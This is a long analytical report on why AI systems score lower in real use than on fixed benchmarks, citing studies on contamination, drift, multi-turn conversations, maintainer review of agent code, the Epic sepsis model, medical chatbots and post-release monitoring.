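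Later models answer nearly every question on the test correctly. On a leaderboard later published by Scale AI, the company behind GSM1k, the top model scored 96.6% and four others scored above 94%. For this leaderboard, Scale AI stopped penalizing correct answers in the wrong format, so its scores run higher than those in the 2024 paper. Small models still memorize. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that an automatic check found signs of memorization on 21–78% of GSM8K samples in four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The check found none when the researchers redefined the arithmetic operators, which gave the problems new solutions.

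### Reading passages that changed

A model may also do worse on unfamiliar text even when it doesn't need to remember the answer. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced the passages in six Wikipedia-based reading tests with later revisions of the same articles. They used eight models with public training data so they could measure how similar each revised passage was to the version the model had trained on. They dropped every question that a model could answer without the passage.

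Accuracy generally fell as the passages became less similar to the training text. On BoolQ, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model answered 71.1% correctly in the most similar group and 12.5% in one of the least similar. Accuracy declined much less steeply on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages. People's accuracy did not consistently fall as similarity decreased, so the revisions had probably not made the questions unanswerable.

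The 12.5% is well below the 50% or so that guessing would give on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions. Wu and colleagues dropped the questions that the model got right without the passage, which left mainly those on which its first guess was wrong. A model that ignored the passage and repeated that guess would score close to zero, so the low score may mean that the model fell back on a mistaken belief when the text was unfamiliar. Wu and colleagues did not select questions based on the mistakes of the people in the study, so the gap between people and models is probably too large.

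Leaked answers probably don't explain the decline, since the models could not answer these questions from memory alone. The result supports the view that accuracy drops as inputs move away from the training data. It applies to models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and nobody can repeat the study on the leading commercial models without access to their training data. The study measures distance from the training text rather than time, so a developer can't use it to predict how much accuracy a system will lose in a year.

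### Recent exams and coding tasks

Many reported drops in score have no such controls. *mmJEE-Eval* (2025) tested models on an Indian engineering entrance exam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored 4 to 5 points lower on the 2025 exam than on those from 2019 to 2024, but with only 190 questions from 2025, a drop of this size could be due to chance. Open models scored slightly higher on the 2025 exam, and two models released after its answers were published had no advantage on it. *ReasoningWeekly* (2025), which uses a new puzzle each week, found no significant difference in scores between puzzles from before and after December 2024.

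*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports a larger drop on AIME, an American mathematics competition. One model solved 58.5% of the problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% of the 30 problems from 2025. The paper attributes the drop mainly to harder or less familiar problems, because the model finished its reasoning less often on the 2025 problems and was right every time it finished. That does not rule out contamination, since a model may also finish sooner on problems it memorized in training.

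Coding results are mixed. Badertdinov and colleagues compared 13 model versions on tasks from January 2025 and tasks from March and April 2025. Only GPT-4.1's score fell noticeably, from 31.1% to 26.7%. The published percentages imply about 117 tasks in the first group and 105 in the second, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

The score gap between fresh tasks and an old fixed suite is much wider. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 solved 39.7% of SWE-bench Verified, a public set of older repair tasks, but only 21.3% of the newest SWE-rebench tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues suspect contamination. Task quality could also contribute to the gap, because people had checked the older tasks by hand, while some of the automatically collected ones may be unclear or impossible. Only two neighbouring pairs among the seven models swapped places in the ranking, which fits the view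 that fixed tests still rank systems correctly.

A similar gap remains for newer models. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, lists GPT-5.2 at 80.0% on SWE-bench Verified. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* summary for February 2026 reports 64.4% for the model's medium setting on 57 fresh tasks, up from the 51.0% AI-Radar reported the previous month. But AI Productivity notes that the February update also removed a limit of 80 steps per task, so the rise doesn't show that the newer tasks were easier.

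### Which cause fits which case

The evidence is strong enough to name a likely cause in four of these cases, but not in the others.

| Case | Most likely cause | Data that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o on LeetCode problems | Contamination | A search of the training data for the problems and their solutions |
| Phi and Mistral on GSM1k | Contamination | The same search for GSM8K |
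| Forecasts of events after the cutoff | Drift | Forecasts of the same events by models with staggered cutoffs |
| Revised Wikipedia passages | Unfamiliar text | The same test on larger models, with people and models answering the same unselected questions |
| 2025 entrance exam and AIME | Unclear | Human results for each year, and scores from a model older than all the exams |
| SWE-bench Verified and SWE-rebench | Unclear | Old and new tasks that pass the same checks, run with the same tools |

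Developers could carry out the searches themselves, but outsiders usually can't. A benchmark's creators can get similar evidence by publishing only a random half of each year's questions. The two halves would then differ only in whether a model could have trained on them, so a gap between their scores would measure contamination. If scores on the unpublished half fell from one year to the next, the cause would have to be drift or difficulty, and the results of people who took both years' tests would help to separate those two. The creators would have to run the tests themselves and trust companies not to train on the questions sent to their models.

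## Whether stronger models still fail on recombined tasks

A test suite with current questions and no leaked answers can still lack the combinations that users ask for. If stronger models lose little accuracy on new combinations, this gap will matter less each year, and a developer could wait for better models. The gap will still matter if each generation of models learns to handle some combinations but fails on more demanding ones. AgentCoMa and OracleLadder can't show which is happening, because they mostly tested models far weaker than the best of late 2026. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points on ten combined tasks, which shows only that a stronger model still had the problem.

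### SCAN, CFQ, COGS and GPT-3

Three well-known tests of recombination train a model on some combinations of words and test it on others. They are SCAN (Lake and Baroni, 2018), CFQ (Keysers and colleagues, 2019) and COGS (Kim and Linzen, 2020).

| Test | Task | Combinations held out of training | Accuracy on familiar combinations | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | Turn commands into actions | "Jump" inside longer commands, such as "jump twice" | Over 99% | About 1% |
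| CFQ | Turn questions into database queries | New compounds of familiar atoms | Over 95% | Under 20% |
| COGS | Turn sentences into logical formulas | Familiar words in new grammatical roles, and deeper nesting | 96–99% | 16–35% |

Later methods largely solved SCAN, CFQ and COGS. In 2021, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber raised an ordinary network's accuracy on COGS from 35% to 81% by changing details of its design and training. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues reached 99% on SCAN by showing an OpenAI code model 14 worked examples in which a command is broken into simpler ones. Drozdov and colleagues extended the method and reached about 95% on CFQ and 99% on COGS. The models in these two prompting studies had trained on large amounts of web text, which may have included the tests. The researchers had also designed the prompts to split each sentence into manageable parts, help that a user's request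 doesn't include.

Press and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 models questions that join two facts, such as a celebrity's country of birth and that country's capital. Larger models recalled more of the separate facts, but still failed about 40% of the combined questions for which they knew both. The paper introduced the term "compositionality gap" for this failure rate, which did not shrink with model size. The gap narrowed when the model wrote out and answered a follow-up question before giving its final answer.

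More recent models can combine some facts without writing out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tests questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, and requires an immediate answer. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions correctly, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. But Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, so newer models are not always better at this.

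### Test questions split across several messages

People often explain what they want bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can still solve familiar test questions when the information arrives this way. One original question is how long someone needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long the person will take to get ready, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages. A model that answers before the message about melting will give three hours instead of five.

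The researchers split 600 questions from six kinds of task into pieces, then checked and edited the pieces by hand. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The researchers ran each question ten times with 15 models, including GPT-4.1, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for more than 200,000 conversations. The table shows scores out of 100 for the models that did worst and best on the original questions.

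| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, whole | Llama 3.1 8B, split | Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole | Gemini 2.5 Pro, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 27.4 | 21.7 | 97.4 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 64.1 | 25.9 | 97.3 | 43.8 |
| Calls to other software | 82.9 | 45.5 | 97.8 | 36.3 |
| Captions for tables | 13.7 | 13.3 | 54.8 | 46.2 |
| Mathematics | 63.9 | 37.4 | 90.2 | 64.3 |
| Summaries with citations | 7.6 | 3.4 | 31.2 | 24.9 |

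When Laban and colleagues split questions into pieces and gave them to models over several messages, every model did worse on every task, and scores fell by an average of 39%. Stronger models lost nearly as much as weaker ones. Llama kept an average of 62.5% of its original score, and Gemini kept 64.5%. Rewording explains little of the drop, because models kept 95% of their original scores when the same pieces were joined into a single message.

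Laban and colleagues divided the loss into a drop in aptitude and a rise in unreliability. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's scores over ten attempts at the same question, and unreliability is the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the questions lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. They conclude that models mostly lose consistency rather than underlying ability.

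That conclusion depends partly on how these measures work. Four of the six tasks score each attempt as right or wrong. Under the usual percentile calculation, a question that a model solves in two to eight of ten attempts scores 100 for both aptitude and unreliability, so a fall from eight successes to two would change neither figure. The result does show that models could often still solve a split question in some attempts, but the fall in average score matters more to a user who asks only once.

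The models tended to propose complete answers too early, guess missing details and then build on their own mistakes. Restating everything in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below its 93.0 on the original questions. Making its output less random barely helped. GPT-4o's translation score, however, did not fall when it received a document two sentences at a time, because it could translate each pair without waiting for the rest.

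In the 2026 conference version, Laban and colleagues describe the experiment as a controlled stress test, not a direct measurement of conversations with real users. They acknowledge that splitting questions into such small pieces is unrealistic and potentially adversarial. When they split 31 complex questions into two to eight pieces, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became unreliable with only two pieces. They think real losses are probably larger, because their simulated user always supplies all the necessary information in the end. But real users could reduce the losses by noticing a wrong answer and starting again.

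### Re-tests on newer models

Laban's team later repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. The true improvement may be only three points, because the article describes the newer loss as a comparison with the same pieces joined in one message. On that basis, the older models' loss was about 36% (1 − 0.61/0.951).

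*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) distinguishes three things a user can do in a long conversation: reveal details gradually, change an earlier detail, or switch to a related task that uses some of the same information. The researchers took a standard test question and used GPT-5.1 to help invent earlier messages that lead up to it, so the last request is always the original question, with its known answer. The table gives GPT-5.5's accuracy when each kind of change happens twice.

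| Changes in the conversation | Mathematics | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single complete request) | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Details revealed gradually | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Details revised | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Task switched | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All three | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

In mathematics, revealing details gradually lowered GPT-5.5's score by only 3 points. The same kind of change had lowered GPT-4.1's score by 21 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 26 on problems from the same source, GSM8K. The experiments differ in the number of messages and in how they simulate the user, so the smaller drop may not be entirely due to the newer model. Still, a drop this small suggests that revealing details gradually has become a much less serious problem on easy mathematics. Part of the remaining difficulty now comes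 from task switches, which lowered GPT-5.5's score by 11.5 points.

The pattern is different in search, where gradual disclosure lowered the score by 19 points and switching tasks lowered it by 3. The losses are also not additive. On database queries, the three kinds of change lowered the score by a total of 22 points when tested separately, but by only 9 when combined in one conversation. Search and database queries have 100 questions each and software repair has 50, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

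Successive versions of GPT did not improve steadily. With all three kinds of change, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each lost 16 points in mathematics, and GPT-5.5 lost 18.5. On software repair, accuracy rose from 0% for GPT-5.1 to 62% for GPT-5.2 and 80% for GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.1 scored zero because it kept using up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn, so its score reflects how it used its tools more than whether it could follow the conversation.

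Task switches seem to be difficult mostly because the model has to work out what the user now wants. After two switches in a mathematics conversation, GPT-5.1 identified the current request correctly 82% of the time, compared with 98% after two gradual disclosures. When Tack and colleagues restated the full current request at every turn, GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries with task switches rose from 65% to 75%, recovering two-thirds of the loss. Some of the invented conversations may also be ambiguous enough that a person would misunderstand them.

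Two other studies report losses in newer systems, though not in all of them. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. According to the paper, this drop does not isolate the effect of depending on earlier conversation, partly because the language model that graded the answers had no access to evidence from earlier tool calls. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that search documents before they answer, with questions spread over several turns. Accuracy and reliability generally fell, but at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

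### Combinations that training can and cannot teach

A developer may not need a larger model to reduce these losses. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to wait until they had enough information, and to answer a split question as they would have answered the whole one. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on split questions rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. The paper describes this kind of failure as largely fixable. If so, the similar losses of weak and strong models in the original study probably came from a habit they had all learned, since most training and testing used complete requests.

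Results in mathematics are less favourable. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used 40 program-generated problem types to train Qwen models on separate skills and test them on problems that combine those skills. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and is rewarded for correct ones. The models improved notably on harder problems of a familiar type, but only to a limited extent on problems that combined skills.

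The combined problems may also require something that the separate ones do not teach. In one example, a model practises finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and the real roots of a polynomial. It must then find the greatest common divisor of

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4.

These factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots. A model that found every real root of both polynomials and looked for matches would find none. It needs to factor polynomials more generally, so failing this problem would not prove that it cannot combine skills it already has.

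Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) avoided this problem in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* by using a puzzle called Countdown. The player must combine given numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target, using each number once. All solutions draw on the same four operations and differ only in how they combine them. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three or four numbers. In one experiment with the smallest model, they left out every puzzle with the pattern A/B + C, along with all the four-number patterns that extend it.

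The model learned the missing patterns anyway, first the three-number version and then the longer ones. Before training, it could already write such expressions but rarely used them for the right puzzles, so it had learned when to apply a combination it had never practised. Training also helped with longer puzzles. Models of all three sizes solved 68–75% of five-number puzzles and 41–45% of six-number puzzles in at least one of 32 attempts.

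Some structures remained harder than others. For example, one way to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8/(3 − 8/3). A model writes from left to right, so it has to commit to dividing 8 before it has written the more complex divisor. Park and colleagues call this a lookahead bottleneck. The table shows how often models were right when they used four-number patterns whose last operation is division.

| Pattern | Example | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
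|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers on each side | (A + B)/(C + D) | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Three numbers on the left | (A + B × C)/D | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Three numbers on the right | A/(B − C/D) | 61% | 76% | 80% |

The gap between the easiest and hardest patterns shrank from 27 points in the smallest model to 11 in the largest. For subtraction, the largest model did slightly better with three numbers on the right than on the left. The comparison somewhat favours the largest model, because its figures come from its best point in training, while those for the other models come from the end of training.

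The Countdown and *OMEGA* results are compatible. Reinforcement learning taught models to arrange four familiar operations in new ways in Countdown, but it helped much less in *OMEGA* when a problem combined methods from different parts of mathematics. Both studies used small models, and neither shows how well the best models of 2026 handle recombined tasks.

### Sixteen correct answers in a row

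Even the strongest models are not completely consistent on simple tasks. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 short questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, which differ in names, order or layout. The researchers ran each question six times on each of 18 models and estimated how often a model would get all four variants right in four attempts each.

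| Model | Right on a single try | Right in all 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

The 85.8% average in the last column does not show a compositionality gap, because the model never has to combine anything. Accumulated error alone can lower the score. If its errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would have a 61% chance of giving 16 right answers in a row. The real figures are higher because errors cluster on certain questions.

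The results on the variants also partly support fixed tests. Among the top 12 models, consistency on the original questions and on the variants differed by at most 4.5 points, so a model's average on one version predicted its average on the others well. But it predicted results on individual questions poorly, because a model that failed in a family usually failed on only one of the four variants.

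Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the error rates do not apply to everyday requests. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in visual perception. In another 8%, the model solved the well-known version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise, which was the closest thing to a recombination failure.

Consistency improved quickly between versions. The share of families in which all 16 attempts were right rose from 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for Fable 5.2. People working without a calculator or other tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, below the single-try scores of the five best models. Kelly and colleagues did not test people on the variants or ask them to repeat their answers, so people's consistency is unknown.

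### Smaller losses or harder combinations

Losses on a particular kind of combination usually shrink once researchers have identified it. Models went from near failure to near-perfect scores on SCAN and COGS in a few years. Revealing a problem gradually now lowers scores only slightly on easy mathematics, and a small model can learn to avoid much of the loss. These results are a reason to wait for stronger models, but much of the progress came from training or prompts aimed at a known weakness, and developers can't do that for a combination nobody has tested.

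The evidence that stronger models still lose accuracy, but on harder combinations, comes from task switches, *OMEGA* and the slow overall improvement on split questions. Tack and colleagues also made database questions harder by removing a hint about the subject. This lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy by 3.6% in relative terms when the request was complete, and by 9.0% when the request changed during the conversation.

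But the choice of tests makes losses look more persistent than they are. When models solve a test, researchers replace it with a harder one, so recent papers will always report failures. Large losses on a new test don't show that models have stopped improving on the combinations people actually use.

Both accounts can be true, and the effect on users then depends on what they ask for. Suppose a newer model's performance drops much less than an older one's on requests with two or four parts, but still drops a lot on requests with eight. Users give the better model larger jobs, so they may still encounter the large drops.

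| Parts in a request | Older model's loss | Newer model's loss | Share of use in year 1 | Share of use in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 20 points | 2 points | 70% | 20% |
| Four | 40 points | 10 points | 20% | 30% |
| Eight | 60 points | 40 points | 10% | 50% |

In this invented example, the older model loses an average of 28 points in year 1. The newer model would lose only 7.4 points if use stayed the same, but it loses 23.4 on year 2's requests. A developer who waited for a better model would see most of the old failures disappear but still have an average loss almost as large as before.

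To decide between the two accounts, evaluators could draw combined requests from records of real use, group them by the number and type of parts, and keep them private. They would test each new model several times on the separate parts and on the whole request. People would try the same requests to identify ambiguous ones. If the drop in performance from parts to whole shrank toward zero in every group, evaluators could keep their fixed suites and wait for models to improve. If it shrank for requests with two parts but not for those with eight, they would have to keep adding larger combinations. They would also need a new sample of requests each year, because the original set cannot show whether users have started asking for larger tasks.

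## Whether the gap comes from requests or from tools, users and scoring

A system can do worse in use than on its test suite even when the requests are the same. The suite's scoring may not match what users need, or users may misunderstand good answers. Sometimes the company has updated the model since the test. Collecting newer requests won't fix these problems, so a developer needs to find the cause before deciding what to change. Williams and colleagues controlled both their replay environment and their use of older conversations, so they could separate the errors each caused. Most evidence on deployed systems doesn't include such a comparison.

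### Code that passes tests but that maintainers reject

SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to decide whether an agent has fixed a bug in a software project. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, checked whether the people who maintain those projects would accept the fixes. Four maintainers from three of the 12 projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of these changes had passed the tests.

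The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, without being told who had written each change. They accepted only 68% of these, so their decisions were partly subjective. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. The adjustment may overstate the gap if the maintainers recognized some of the human changes and accepted them for that reason.

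Changed requests cannot explain this gap, because the tests and the maintainers' reviews covered the same code for the same tasks. Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the reported fault or broke other code, which the tests should ideally have caught. Others were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were not meant to measure. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models', so a team choosing by test score alone could have picked a model whose code needed more tidying.

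METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and METR found only weak evidence that acceptance rates were improving more slowly than test scores.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different but valid solution. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 tasks and found a valid change for only one task.

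Data from real projects also show that agents' code needs extra work after the tests. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 accepted changes by coding agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects over the same period. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. Agents may have received different kinds of tasks, which could explain part of the difference. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 companies and found that coding agents led to longer reviews and that a larger share of code updates needed revision.

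### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

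Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of only 0.63 in 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system.

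Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%, and caught the other 843. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, so about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. In 183 of the cases it caught, the patient had not received antibiotics in time, which is one such patient for every 38 stays with an alert.

Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from scoring. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could do well on Epic's test partly by reflecting what doctors already suspected. The Michigan team used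 a clinical definition of sepsis and excluded the model's scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two groups defined sepsis and its timing differently.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and that each hospital needs to tune the model before use. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it could not have caught any of the missed cases. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the AUC of 0.63, which is calculated across all thresholds.

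Differences between hospitals also affect performance. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) applied one definition of sepsis to 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. The original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Because the definition was the same everywhere, this range must come mostly from differences in patients and medical practice.

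The same study tested Epic's second version, released in 2022, which each health system had adjusted using data from its own past patients. The new version did better than the original at all four systems. The table shows its results with the alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed (0–100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
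| Alerted patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |

Epic's own figures for this version, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to these. The model did best where more cases began in the emergency department, probably because infections acquired outside a hospital are easier to recognize. A hospital also can't copy another's threshold. Emory's threshold of 37 would catch far fewer patients at Michigan than the 14 needed there.

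Even these results depend on which cases the researchers counted and how they tested the scores. They left out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases because those patients met the criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available, when the model's scores are unreliable. When they also tested whether each score predicted sepsis within the next four hours, Michigan's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.75, and only 2% of the scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis in that time.

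### Sepsis alerts during the pandemic

COVID-19 changed the patients the original model was scoring. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the week three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the week three weeks after it. The number of hospital patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634 while alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

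Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so a smaller share of the remaining patients were at low risk. Even if the hospitals had lost only patients without alerts, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. The share rose to 21%, so there must also have been more alerts. The researchers point to sicker patients as the reason.

This is clear evidence that changed inputs raised the number of alerts. It does not show that the model became less accurate, because the researchers did not measure accuracy, and a larger share of the alerts may even have been right. Nurses still had 43% more alerts to deal with, and after they complained, Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020.

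### Medical advice from chatbots

A person who asks a chatbot for medical advice has to describe the symptoms and then act on the answer. An Oxford-led team tested both steps in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025). They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

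When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models did no better than the control group, naming a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and choosing the right course of action in under 44.2%.

The models' medical knowledge was the same in both tests, so the loss came from the conversation. Participants often left out important details, so the models received worse descriptions than the scenarios they were tested on. The models also often mentioned a relevant condition that the participant then left out of the final answer. Replaying participants' messages to a new model would show only the effect of the missing details.

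Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the participant. These simulated users did better than real people, and the simulated results only weakly predicted what people would do. A likely reason is that a language model describes symptoms more completely than people do and more easily picks out the diagnosis in a reply. Developers who test a chatbot on simulated users may therefore miss mistakes that real users make.

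The participants were acting out scenarios rather than seeking help for their own illness, and the three models are now old. A newer model that asks better questions might recover some of the missing details, but a medical exam score would not show whether it did.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In the summer of 2023, many people believed that GPT-4 was getting worse. For *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to OpenAI's March and June versions. The table combines results from the revised paper with the original prime-number result, as reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

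| Test of GPT-4 | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing primes (500 primes only) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Telling primes from composites (500 of each) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that passed without editing | 52% | 10% |
| Code that passed after removing extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Questions answered through a search agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |

The original test contained only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers instead. They found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". In their view, the model's default guess had changed, but both versions were equally poor at testing for primes.

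The revised test, with equal numbers of primes and composites, still shows a drop of 33 points. If the March version again got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have recognized about 70% of the composites. But more than half of the composites in the range used are even, which makes them easy to recognize. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every composite with a factor below 30. The March version may therefore have recognized easy composites without being able to check hard ones.

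The June version had also stopped showing its reasoning, although the prompt asked it to think step by step. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the 33-point drop came from the June version no longer following the instruction.

Formatting explains the fall in working code. The June version of GPT-4 put markers around its code that websites use to display code neatly, but they stopped the code from running. Once Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed the markers, the June version solved 35 of the 50 problems, compared with 26 for the March version. A programmer who copied the code by hand would have seen an improvement, while a company whose software ran each answer directly would have seen its failure rate rise from 48% to 90%. The search agent had trouble with the March version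 instead, because some of that version's answers, including correct ones, were in a format the agent could not read.

The update also made GPT-4 worse at following combined instructions, which tests of each instruction alone would have missed. Between versions, its success at three simple text edits, such as adding a comma after each word, changed by no more than four points. But its accuracy fell by 24% when the researchers asked it to add commas and remove quotation marks together.

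A fixed suite works well for finding changes like these. In 2023 OpenAI offered dated versions of its models so developers could delay an update, but Narayanan and Kapoor noted that it kept each version for only a few months.

### What monitoring after release can add

A developer can narrow down the cause of a problem by combining a fixed suite with monitoring, which means measuring a system while people are using it. The table gives the simplest cases, assuming the developer reruns the suite on the live system, grades a random sample of recent replies and records what users achieve.

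| Fixed suite | Graded replies | Users' results | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | Worse | The model, its tools or its settings |
| Unchanged | Worse | Worse | New kinds of requests, or correct answers that have changed |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Worse | How people use the replies, or qualities that the grading leaves out |

GPT-4's formatting change belongs in the first row for a company that ran its code directly. A chatbot whose users began to overlook correct advice would belong in the third. Several causes can operate at once, so the table is only a starting point.

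*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, describes the practical difficulties of monitoring, based on 87 papers and three workshops with government and outside experts. Correct answers for live requests are often late, expensive or never available. Developers also lack agreed baselines and find it hard to tell when performance has drifted.

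An evaluator needs about 690 graded replies from each of two weeks to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% between them. If an expert takes an hour to grade each reply, that is 690 hours of work a week. Surveying users takes less expert time, but one workshop participant warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, so the results can make a system look worse than it is.

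Developers can monitor requests without knowing the correct answers, but they will also get alarms about harmless changes. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a week and the share of summaries rises from 20% to 20.5%. A standard test would find this change statistically significant. Yet even if the system is 20 percentage points less accurate on summaries than on other requests, its average accuracy falls by only 0.1 points. A developer who tests 100 categories each week at the usual 5% significance level will also get about five false alarms a week when nothing has changed. An alarm should therefore depend on how much a change is likely to affect accuracy, as well as on whether it is statistically significant.

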